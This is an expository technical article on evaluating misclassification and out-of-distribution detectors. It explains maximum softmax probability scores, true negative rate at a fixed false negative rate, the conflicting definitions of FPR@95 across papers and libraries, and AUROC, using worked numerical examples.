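# Metrics for misclassification and out-of-distribution detection: true negative rate at a fixed false negative rate, AUROC and their pitfalls

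## Two detection tasks and the four rates that describe them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs into ten kinds of object, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It returns a class for every input, even when that class is wrong or the input belongs to none of the classes. A detector is a second rule that keeps some of the classifier's answers and rejects the rest. Misclassification detection means rejecting the wrong answers. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means rejecting inputs of a different kind from those the classifier learned to label, whatever answer it gave. Inputs of the kind it learned to label are in-distribution (ID).

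Papers on both tasks mostly report the same two figures. One is the share of bad inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to wrongly reject a fixed share of good ones, commonly 5%. The other is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. Both can mislead a reader who compares classifiers, test datasets or papers. Both are calculated from four counts, which depend on which inputs we decide the detector should keep.

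### A score and a threshold

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 new images. The network labelled 92.92% of them correctly and the other 708 incorrectly. A label alone doesn't show whether it is correct, so a system built around such a network must also decide, for every image, whether to accept the label or pass the image to a person or a slower model.

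To make that decision the detector needs a number for each input, the confidence score. The cheapest one is a by-product of the classification. A neural classifier computes a raw number $z_k(x)$, the logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{\sum_j \exp(z_j(x))}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. The detector can use that largest value, the maximum softmax probability, as its score, $s(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, give the usual rule, in which the system outputs its prediction if $s(x) \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and abstains otherwise. With a threshold of 0.6, the system outputs its prediction for an image whose three class probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, but abstains if they are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15.

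Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) popularized this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested it on image, text and speech tasks and found that it tends to be larger for correct answers than for wrong answers or OOD inputs. They proposed it as a baseline for later methods to beat, along with a common set of tasks and measures for comparing methods. The measures have since been used beyond ordinary classifiers. For example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies them to detecting wrong steps in a language model's written reasoning.

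The baseline has been hard to beat. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared it on many kinds of altered data with methods from several research communities that had rarely compared their results, and it performed best overall. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, count it among the most competitive OOD methods, although they harshly criticize the whole approach. Its structural weakness, as Shin and Kim point out, is that it reduces everything the network computed about an image to one number. In one widely used network, the last layer before the classification describes an image with 768 numbers, and for any given image, a small change in 767 of the 768 possible directions barely changes the score. If a confident error differs from a confident correct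 answer only along those directions, the score cannot distinguish them.

The maximum softmax probability is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel had a CIFAR-10 classifier that was wrong on 4.96% of the test images, and its maximum softmax probability on those images averaged 80%. A handwritten-digit classifier given random noise predicted digits with an average maximum probability of 91%. Someone who took these numbers as the chance of being right would trust many bad answers. The score can still be useful for detection, which only requires most good inputs to score above a threshold and most bad ones below it. If the good inputs cluster at 99%, a score of 80% is low enough to flag.

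Conversely, scores can be accurate as probabilities but useless for detection. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a classifier's "malignant" answers are right 70% of the time and its "benign" answers 80% of the time. Giving every malignant answer a confidence of 0.7 and every benign one 0.8 would match the observed frequencies. But all malignant answers would then share one score, so no threshold could reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones.

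### Two ways of labelling the same inputs

Evaluating a detector requires knowing which inputs it should have kept, and the two tasks use different criteria for this.

In misclassification detection, the grader compares the classifier's answer $\hat{y}(x)$ with the true class $y$. A correct decision is one to keep, and a wrong decision is one to reject. In OOD detection the grader asks only where the input came from. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the CIFAR-10 test images as their ID inputs and mixed in photographs from a dataset of scenes, or images of random noise. Li and colleagues use the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. No answer available to the network is right, so the best outcome is a rejection. (A blurred cat is a less tidy case, since "cat" is still the correct label for it, and researchers disagree about whether a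 detector should reject such inputs.)

The same score often serves for both tasks, but it suits misclassification detection better than out-of-distribution detection. A low maximum softmax probability means that the network's output is spread over several of its classes. This is fairly direct evidence that the chosen class may be wrong, but weaker evidence that the input is out-of-distribution, and Li and colleagues base their criticism on this difference. A network that separates cars from trucks may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars. It may also give a low score to an ordinary but ambiguous vehicle, although it learned to label such inputs.

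The two labels also differ in that "wrong decision" depends on the classifier, while the OOD label does not. The label "wrong decision" contains $\hat{y}(x)$, the classifier's own output, so retraining or replacing the classifier removes some errors and introduces new ones on other images. As Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) note in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, every model induces its own binary classification problem. This matters a good deal for comparisons, because two detectors built on different classifiers are evaluated on different problems, even if the 10,000 test images are the same. The airplane, by contrast, is out-of-distribution for every cat-and-dog classifier, and Jaeger and colleagues accordingly describe the outlier label as "classifier-agnostic".

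Hendrycks and Gimpel asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy alongside the detector's results. Otherwise, a perfect detection score could be misleading: if a classifier is always wrong, every answer the detector flags is an error, so it gets a perfect score on one common measure of error detection.

### The four counts and their rates

From here on, a positive is an input that the detector should keep, which is a correctly classified input in misclassification detection and an ID input in OOD detection. A negative is an input that it should reject. Jaeger and colleagues define their counts for misclassification the same way, but some papers, including Ashukha and colleagues', call the OOD inputs positive.

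Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test images, 9,500 correctly and 500 wrongly. This 5% error rate is close to the 4.96% of the CIFAR-10 classifier above. A detector with threshold $\tau$ rejects 475 of the correct decisions and 250 of the wrong ones. The table gives the count for each of the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | The input | The detector | Rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
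| True positive (TP) | should be kept | keeps it | TPR = TP / (TP + FN) | 9,025 of 9,500 = 95% |
| False negative (FN) | should be kept | rejects it | FNR = FN / (TP + FN) | 475 of 9,500 = 5% |
| True negative (TN) | should be rejected | rejects it | TNR = TN / (TN + FP) | 250 of 500 = 50% |
| False positive (FP) | should be rejected | keeps it | FPR = FP / (TN + FP) | 250 of 500 = 50% |

TPR and FNR add up to 1, as do TNR and FPR, so one rate from each pair determines the other two. This detector has an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 50%, which means it rejects one in twenty correct decisions and catches half of the errors.

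Each rate has only one kind of input in its denominator. An FNR of 5% is a share of the 9,500 correct answers, while a TNR of 50% is a share of the 500 errors. The detector therefore rejects nearly two correct answers for every error it catches (475 against 250), even though the FNR is much smaller than the TNR. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with an undetected error, which the rates don't measure. The rejections reduce the share of wrong answers from 5% to 2.7% (250 of the remaining 9,275).

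The same bookkeeping works on published results. In one of Gogulapati's tests the score was the entropy of the softmax output, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, and the detector kept the images with low entropy. It kept 84.82% of the 10,000, and 2.05% of those had wrong labels. That makes about 174 errors among the 8,482 images kept. Since the classifier made 708 errors in all, the detector caught about 534 of them, a TNR of 75%. It also rejected about 984 of the 9,292 correct labels, an FNR of 10.6%. The TNR is higher than in the round-number example, but so is the price in lost correct answers, and from these two pairs of rates alone one cannot say which detector is better. (Gogulapati chose the threshold to keep the error rate among accepted images under 5%, with no target for the FNR.)

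### Why plain accuracy does not work for detectors

Detection accuracy, the percentage of images that the detector correctly keeps or rejects, is simpler to report, but it can favour a detector that never rejects anything. In the example, the detector is right on 9,025 + 250 = 9,275 of the 10,000 images, an accuracy of 92.75%. A detector that never rejects anything scores 95%, because it keeps all 9,500 correctly classified images.

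So the detector that catches half of the errors gets a lower mark than no detector at all. The reason is the weighting. If $\pi$ is the share of positives in the test set, then

$$\text{detection accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{TNR}$$

and with $\pi = 0.95$ the TPR counts nineteen times as much as the TNR. At an FNR of 5%, a detector that catches no errors whatsoever scores 90.25%, and one that catches all 500 scores 95.25%. The entire range from useless to flawless fits into five percentage points, and a detector has to catch more than 95% of the errors before it overtakes the policy of keeping everything. Gogulapati's figures show the same thing on real data. The entropy detector's accuracy works out at about 88.4%, while keeping every image would have scored 92.92%.

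Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this imbalance as their reason for not using accuracy, since a detector can score well by always guessing the class that is far more common. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a catalogue of such pitfalls from biomedical imaging, recommends a partial remedy for metrics that are sensitive to imbalance, which is to report the score of a random guesser that takes the class frequencies into account. In the running example, such a guesser would reject 5% of the images at random, on average 475 correct decisions and 25 wrong ones. Its FNR is 5%, the same as the real detector's, but its TNR is also 5%, against the real detector's 50%. The real detector therefore catches ten times as many errors, yet its detection accuracy is only 2.25 points higher than the guesser's 90.5%.

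The problem is slightly different in OOD detection, because the experimenter decides how many OOD inputs to include. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, CIFAR-10 images made up about 33% of the inputs when mixed with scene photographs and 49% when mixed with random noise. A detector that kept every input would therefore have had a detection accuracy of about 33% in the first test and 49% in the second, with the same classifier and the same ID images, only because the experimenters had more scenes than noise images to add.

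TPR and TNR do not shift with the mixture in this way, since each is computed over inputs of one kind, but they have to be read together. A higher threshold rejects more inputs of both kinds, which raises both the TNR and the FNR. A TNR reported without its FNR is therefore uninformative, because rejecting every image gives a TNR of 100%.

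## True negative rate at a fixed false negative rate: computation, purpose and conflicting names

A TNR can only be interpreted alongside its FNR, so most authors fix the FNR in advance, usually at 5%, and report the corresponding TNR. Many papers call this TNR at 5% FNR "TNR at 95% TPR", or report its complement, the share of bad inputs that the detector accepts, as "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR@95. The name FPR@95 is ambiguous because other authors use it for a different quantity, which can rank the best detector by this measure last.

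### Computing the figure

The calculation starts from two lists of scores, one for the positives in the test data and one for the negatives.

1. Sort the scores of the $n$ positives from lowest to highest: $s_{(1)} \leq s_{(2)} \leq \dots \leq s_{(n)}$.
2. Take 5% of $n$, rounded down, and call it $k$. Set the threshold at the next score up, $\tau = s_{(k+1)}$, so that $k$ positives fall below it.
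3. Count the negatives that score below $\tau$ and divide by the number of negatives.

Suppose a classifier gives 20 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Then $k = 1$, and the threshold is the second-lowest score among the correct answers. If the lowest two are 0.52 and 0.61, the threshold is 0.61, and the detector wrongly rejects the correct answer that scored 0.52. If the wrong answers score 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.93, three of the five fall below 0.61, so the TNR is 60%. In the earlier example with 9,500 correct answers, the threshold is the 476th-lowest score, and the detector wrongly rejects 475 of them.

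The TNR depends only on the order of the scores. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, $s(x) < \tau$ exactly when $g(s(x)) < g(\tau)$, so replacing every score by its logarithm, for example, leaves the TNR unchanged. A badly overconfident score can therefore still have a high TNR.

Some adjustments look like harmless rescaling but aren't. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability. Logits of (2, 0, 0) give a score of 0.79, and logits of (2, 1, −10) give 0.73. With $T = 10$ the scores become 0.38 and 0.45, so the order flips. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built an influential OOD detector, ODIN, partly on temperature scaling, with $T$ as high as 1000. (The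 other part is a small change to each image that raises its score, and which tends to raise the scores of ID images more.)

The chance level is 5%, as with the random guesser above, so a TNR of 30% is much better than guessing, although it may sound poor. The TNR can fall below chance if bad inputs tend to get unusually high scores. One network that Liang and colleagues tested gave random noise such high maximum softmax probabilities that the baseline detector rejected only 0.8% of it.

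Ties complicate the second step. Suppose that five classifiers vote on each input and the score is the number of votes for the winning class. Rejecting inputs with fewer than four votes loses 1% of the positives and catches 20% of the negatives. Rejecting those with fewer than five votes loses 7% and catches 50%. No threshold loses exactly 5%, and software packages deal with this differently:

- The Python libraries detectors and probly use the first threshold at which the TPR reaches the target. This matches the steps above and gives a TNR of 20%.
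- The calculation in torch-uncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.metrics.classification.fpr* uses whichever attainable rate is nearest to the target. Since 7% is nearer to 5% than 1% is, this rule gives 50%.
- Linear interpolation between the two thresholds gives 40%. An operator could actually achieve this by rejecting a random two-thirds of the four-vote inputs, along with everything below them. The code of detectors contains a line for interpolation, but the developers have switched it off.

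The three rules give nearly the same result when there are thousands of distinct scores. If the scores are coarse or the test set is small, the choice of rule can change the result by more than the difference between two methods.

### Why researchers fix the loss of good inputs

The FNR is the fraction of good inputs that a detector wrongly flags. An operator who can tolerate flagging 5% of them sets the threshold accordingly, and the TNR is the fraction of bad inputs that the detector then catches. When bad inputs are rare, the FNR also determines nearly all of the extra work. If a service gets 10,000 ordinary requests and 10 strange ones a day, a detector with an FNR of 5% sends its staff 500 ordinary requests and at most 10 strange ones.

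The second step uses only the positives, which is useful in OOD detection because operators seldom know what OOD inputs will turn up. A hospital that classifies chest X-rays can set its threshold on the chest X-rays it already has, before the first unsuitable scan arrives. The FNR then stays near 5% whatever the unsuitable scans look like, as long as future chest X-rays resemble the earlier ones. The TNR, however, describes only the OOD inputs in the test. In misclassification detection, the operator needs labelled data to find the positives, but still sets the threshold without using the scores of the errors.

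Bad inputs could still influence a published result. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset to choose ODIN's temperature and how much it changes each image, selecting the values that let the fewest OOD images through. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) objected that such images are often unavailable in advance, and showed that their method still worked well when tuned on ID data alone.

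Fixing the FNR also makes very different scores comparable. Lee and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance between the network's internal description of an input and the nearest class average, which accounts for how the training data spread in each direction. Their score is minus the squared distance, so it ranges from minus infinity to zero, while the maximum softmax probability lies between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.6 therefore makes sense only for the softmax score. Setting each threshold at the 5% quantile of that score on ID inputs makes both methods reject 5% of ID inputs. At this FNR, on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with photographs of house numbers, the maximum softmax probability rejected 32.5% of the house numbers and the full Mahalanobis method rejected 96.4%.

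### The best possible score

Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of input $x$ among the positives and $q(x)$ its density among the negatives. A 1933 theorem of Neyman and Pearson implies that the likelihood ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, used as a confidence score, achieves the highest possible TNR at every FNR.

The reasoning is the same as for spending a fixed budget. Suppose that inputs come in only four kinds:

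| Kind of input | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Negatives' share divided by positives' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 40% | 13.3 |
| B | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| C | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| D | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |

Rejecting a kind of input loses its share of the positives and catches its share of the negatives. If the detector may lose at most 5% of the positives, it should reject the kinds with the most negatives relative to positives, A and B, which together catch 60% of the negatives. Using the whole 5% on C would catch only 30%.

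The general proof is hardly longer. Let $R^*$ be the set of inputs with $q(x) > \gamma\, p(x)$, where $\gamma$ is the value at which $R^*$ contains exactly the permitted share of positives. Let $R$ be any other set that a detector might reject without exceeding the budget. Write $P$ and $Q$ for the shares of positives and negatives in a set. Inputs in $R^*$ but not in $R$ have $q > \gamma p$, and inputs in $R$ but not in $R^*$ have $q \leq \gamma p$, so

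$$Q(R^*) - Q(R) \;\geq\; \gamma \left[ P(R^*) - P(R) \right] \;\geq\; 0$$

and $R^*$ catches at least as many negatives as $R$.

Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for real images, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable detector. It does clarify what a detector should try to estimate, and the answer differs between the two tasks. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, worked it out for misclassification. If $e(x)$ is the true probability that the classifier's answer to $x$ is wrong, and $\pi$ the overall share of correct answers, Bayes' rule gives

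$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{e(x)}{1 - e(x)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

The second factor is the same for every input, so the ideal detector rejects the answers most likely to be wrong. The maximum softmax probability is a natural estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, and it would be ideal if it ranked the inputs correctly, even if the probabilities themselves were inaccurate.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the theorem to OOD detection and point out that the ideal score, the likelihood ratio, depends only on how common an input is in each population, not on how hard it is to label. The ideal detector may therefore keep an ambiguous input that a detector using the maximum softmax probability would reject, which supports Li and colleagues' criticism. The density $q$ also depends on which OOD inputs one has in mind, so in general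 no single score is ideal for all of them.

Granese and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the TNR. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between positives and negatives, which is 0 if the two populations are identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector, FNR + FPR is at least $1 - d$, so the TNR at 5% FNR can't exceed $0.05 + d$. If $d = 0.6$, no detector using the same input can exceed 65%. A low TNR may therefore come from errors that look just like correct decisions, which a better score couldn't fix.

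### Why 5%?

The theory gives no reason to prefer 5%, since the likelihood ratio is also the best score at 1% and 20%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, argue for using one strict threshold because it allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, which may have nearly identical averages over all thresholds. Their argument supports a strict threshold but not a particular number, and they use a level of 95% for images and 90% for text.

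Real scores are not ideal, and their ranking can depend on the number. A simple model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that the scores of the positives follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, and the scores of the negatives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The threshold that loses 5% of the positives is $m - 1.645$, so

$$\text{TNR at 5\% FNR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - 1.645}{s}\right)$$

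where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal population below $t$. For an FNR of 1% or 20%, 2.326 or 0.842 replaces 1.645. The table compares three detectors, named after the spread of their negatives' scores, that all have the same AUROC of 95%.

| Detector | $m$ | $s$ | TNR at 1% FNR | TNR at 5% FNR | TNR at 20% FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.839 | 0.5 | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| Equal | 2.326 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 93% |
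| Wide | 3.678 | 2 | 75% | 85% | 92% |

At false negative rates of 1% and 5%, Wide has the highest TNR and Narrow the lowest. At 20% the order is reversed. Narrow's negatives are clustered tightly around zero, so the threshold is below most of them when few false negatives are allowed, but raising it somewhat puts it above nearly all of them. Wide's negatives are spread out, so its TNR rises more slowly. Some of them score as high as typical positives and stay above the threshold even when many false negatives are allowed.

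A sensible choice of FNR depends on the detector as well as on the harm done by errors. With 9,500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones, as before, raising the FNR from 5% to 20% rejects 1,425 more correct answers. With Narrow, this catches about 163 more errors, or one for roughly every nine additional correct answers rejected. With Wide, it catches about 38 more, or one for roughly every 37. If an undetected error does twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, the higher FNR is worthwhile for Narrow but not for Wide.

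The 5% false negative rate is a convention, useful mainly because so many papers share it. A service with very rare bad inputs might need 0.1%, and a medical screening programme might accept 20%. Also reporting the TNR at 1% and 20% adds only two columns to a table and shows whether the methods rank the same at those rates.

### One name for two figures

Liang and colleagues call ID images positive, as in this section. They define FPR at 95% TPR as the probability that the detector classifies an OOD image as ID when it correctly accepts 95% of ID images. In their leading example, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and cropped images from another dataset as the OOD data, ODIN reduced this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, which is equivalent to raising the TNR at 5% FNR from 65.3% to 95.7%.

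The ODIN paper also reports a "detection error" at this threshold, which is the average of the FNR and the FPR. Because the FNR is fixed at 5%, the detection error can't fall below 2.5%, and ODIN often reaches that minimum on random noise. The `detectors` library uses the same name for the lowest error over all thresholds, with the FNR and FPR weighted by the actual mixture of inputs. That error is zero for a perfect detector.

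Lee and colleagues kept the convention in 2018 but reported the true negative rate instead of the false positive rate, as "TNR at TPR 95%", so higher is better. With CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, as the ID data and photographs of scenes as the OOD data, their method rejected 90.9% of the OOD images and ODIN rejected 45.6%. They used the same measure for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier, with normal images as the positives and altered images as the negatives.

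DOCTOR (Granese and colleagues) instead fixes the share of errors that the detector rejects at 95% and reports the share of correct decisions that it also rejects. This is called the false rejection rate at 95% true rejection rate, or FRR at 95% TRR, and lower is better. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy, the maximum softmax probability had an FRR of 18.2%, and the best version of the paper's own method had 13.4%. On 10,000 test images, an FRR of 18.2% means rejecting about 1,730 correct answers to catch 475 of the 500 errors. On reviews of software products, where the classifier's accuracy was 73%, the maximum softmax probability rejected 86.6% of the correct answers, so a detector that strict would leave few of the classifier's predictions in use.

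The measure suits someone who starts from a safety requirement and wants to know how many false rejections it entails. But the threshold now depends on the errors, which are scarcer than correct answers and change with every classifier. The term "false rejection" is clear because it describes what happened to the input, so the reader needn't know which inputs a paper calls positive.

FPR@95 has no such safeguard. In the 2018 paper on Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a detector on a large collection of unrelated examples, Hendrycks and colleagues call OOD inputs positive because the detector is meant to find them. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for OOD detection, also calls OOD inputs positive, citing the usual practice in machine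 learning, and lists "FPR@95" among its three measures. By these definitions, FPR@95 is the OOD counterpart of DOCTOR's measure.

| Source | Name | Fixed at 95% | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | FPR at 95% TPR | ID inputs kept | OOD inputs kept |
| Lee and colleagues | TNR at TPR 95% | ID inputs kept | OOD inputs rejected |
| Granese and colleagues | FRR at 95% TRR | Errors rejected | Correct decisions rejected |
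| Hendrycks and colleagues | FPR95 | OOD inputs rejected | ID inputs rejected |
| Zhang and colleagues | FPR@95 | OOD inputs rejected | ID inputs rejected |

Readers can't tell from the values alone which definition a paper used. For the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report the 34.7% mentioned above, and Hendrycks and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.9%. The first is the share of OOD images that the detector accepted when it rejected 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. The second is the share of CIFAR-10 images that it rejected when it caught 95% of the OOD inputs. The networks and the OOD data also differed, so the match is a coincidence, though a reader could easily mistake it for a replication.

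### How the two readings can reverse a ranking

In the normal model, both readings are easy to calculate. With ID inputs as positives, FPR@95 is 1 minus the TNR at 5% FNR. With OOD inputs as positives, the threshold has to sit above 95% of the OOD scores, at $1.645s$, and the figure is the share of ID inputs below it:

$$\text{FPR@95 with OOD positive} = \Phi(1.645\,s - m)$$

| Detector | FPR@95, ID positive | FPR@95, OOD positive |
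|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 35% | 15% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% |
| Wide | 15% | 35% |

Lower is better in both columns. Wide has the lower value if ID inputs count as positive, and Narrow has the lower value if OOD inputs do, even though the scores, test data and name of the measure are the same. Wide does badly in the second column because a few of its OOD inputs have high scores. Catching 95% of the OOD inputs requires a threshold of 3.29, not far below the average ID score of 3.678, so 35% of the ID inputs are wrongly flagged as OOD. The two columns agree for Equal, as they do whenever the ID and OOD scores have the same spread, but there is no reason to expect equal spread in real scores.

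The choice of which side to fix also determines whether several OOD test sets share one threshold. Suppose Equal is also tested on a harder set, whose scores average 1 instead of 0. With the ID side fixed, the threshold stays at 0.681, and the TNR is 75% on the easy set and 37% on the hard one. A user can run that detector and expect both results. With the OOD side fixed, the threshold is 1.645 for the easy set and 2.645 for the hard one, and the detector loses 25% and 63% of ID inputs. A detector can't use both thresholds at once, and in practice the user doesn't know which kind of OOD input is coming. An average over several OOD sets, such as the 34.9% above, therefore combines results from different thresholds.

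Fixing the error rate on OOD inputs is still reasonable for some uses. Hendrycks and colleagues note that catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms can be of great practical value, and someone guarding against a well-understood danger may care about little else. A detector that catches 85% of anomalies with few false alarms is no use to them if it can't catch the remaining 15%. For a general comparison of OOD detectors, though, fixing the error rate on ID inputs seems the better default, because someone could actually set the corresponding threshold.

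Some papers mix the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with medical images, calls OOD samples positive but describes FPR@95 as the FPR when 95% of the ID data is "correctly classified". If OOD samples are positive, the FPR is the share of ID samples flagged as OOD, so taken literally, this description makes it always 5%. *OpenMIBOOD* says it adopts OpenOOD's measures, which suggests that the 95% refers to OOD samples, but its description fits Liang and colleagues' version better.

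*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) deliberately uses both thresholds fixed on good inputs and thresholds fixed on faults. It tests detectors that monitor an agent landing a simulated spacecraft for faults such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine. For most detectors, it sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores on fault-free runs, which fixes the share of good inputs wrongly flagged. Its FPR at 0.95 counts faulty moments as positives, so it measures the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of them, not at the alarm thresholds set on fault-free runs.

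### Telling which figure a paper reports

Readers can first check which inputs are held at 95%. "When 95% of in-distribution samples are accepted" is clear, but "at 95% TPR" is ambiguous unless the positive class is specified. The phrase "correctly classified" can also mislead, because here it usually means that the detector recognized an in-distribution (ID) input as ID, even though the classifier may have given it the wrong label. An arrow in a table showing whether higher or lower is better distinguishes TNR from FPR, but not the two versions of FPR@95, since lower is better for both. Both versions also have a chance level of 95%.

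If the text is unclear, the code may show which inputs get the label 1 and whether a high score means "keep" or "reject". The detectors library gives ID inputs the label 1 and returns both the FPR and the TNR at 95% TPR in Liang and colleagues' sense. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, OOD inputs have the label 1, so its "FPR95TPR" is the share of ID inputs rejected. Its documentation nevertheless links this measure to Liang and colleagues' paper, which uses the opposite definition.

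Argument names and comments are less reliable than the calculation. In torch-uncertainty's code, the user has to specify a positive label, but the calculation never uses it and always counts OOD inputs as positive. It also expects higher scores for OOD inputs, although the documentation calls them confidence scores. The research script *metric_utils.py* works with whichever scores the user passes first. One comment describes these as the scores of outliers or wrongly predicted examples, while a variable elsewhere in the file treats them as ID, so only the line that calls the function shows which they are. A library from deel-ai avoids some of this ambiguity by letting the user name both rates and the level, as in its default "fpr95tpr", but the user still has to know that OOD inputs have the label 1 by default.

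If the code can be run, a small artificial test is quicker than reading it. The test can use 100 ID inputs, 80 with a confidence of 3 and 20 with a confidence of 1, and 100 OOD inputs that all have a confidence of 2. To keep 95% of the ID inputs, the detector has to accept everything, so code that fixes the ID side returns an FPR of 100%. To catch 95% of the OOD inputs, it has to reject everything at 2 or below, so code that fixes the OOD side returns 20%. A result of 80% means that the code fixes the OOD side but is written for scores that are higher for OOD inputs. Reversing the sign of the confidences corrects this.

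If neither the text nor the code shows which inputs are the positives, a reported FPR@95 can't be converted to the TNR at 5% FNR. Subtracting it from 100% gives that TNR only when ID inputs are the positives. When OOD inputs are the positives, the conversion requires the individual scores. Narrow's FPR@95 of 15%, for example, corresponds to a TNR of 65%, but a detector with a different spread of scores could have the same FPR@95 and a very different TNR.

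## AUROC: what it measures and when it disagrees with the fixed-rate figure

The TNR at 5% FNR describes a detector at one threshold, and the 5% is only a convention. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) avoids the choice of threshold by combining all thresholds into one number, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted it for this reason, and in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found no paper on OOD detection that left it out. But most of the thresholds AUROC combines reject far more good inputs than an operator would accept, so two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different TNRs at 5% FNR.

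### Counting pairs

Suppose a detector gives three correct answers the confidence scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer scores higher in all but one of them, 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

The same number is an area on a graph. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which engineers first used for radar signals, plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold falls:

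| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The curve moves right only when the detector keeps another wrong answer, so the area under it consists of one column per wrong answer, each 1/2 wide. A column's height is the share of correct answers that score above that wrong answer, which is 2/3 for the one at 0.6 and 1 for the one at 0.3. The area is ½ · ⅔ + ½ · 1 = 5/6.

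In general, with $n_+$ positives scoring $s_i$ and $n_-$ negatives scoring $t_j$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a correct pair. If the lowest correct answer had scored 0.6 instead of 0.4, the AUROC would be 5.5/6, or 92%. Not all software does this. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out, some tools resolve every tie against the detector, which here gives 83% again. As with the 5% threshold, ties matter most when the scores are coarse.

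A random score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect ranking has 100%. Like the TNR at 5% FNR, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Its advantage over FPR@95 is that it doesn't depend on which class a paper calls positive. Swapping the labels and changing the sign of the scores leaves every correctly ranked pair correctly ranked.

### What the average includes

One can also go through the example by correct answers. With the threshold at 0.9 or 0.7, the detector rejects both wrong answers, a TNR of 100%. With the threshold at 0.4, it rejects one of the two, a TNR of 50%. The average of the three is again 83%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove the general version, in which AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR over thresholds drawn from the positives' scores. When there are many positives, these thresholds cover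 all false negative rates from 0 to 100% evenly, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TNR}(u)\, du$$

where $\text{TNR}(u)$ is the TNR at an FNR of $u$.

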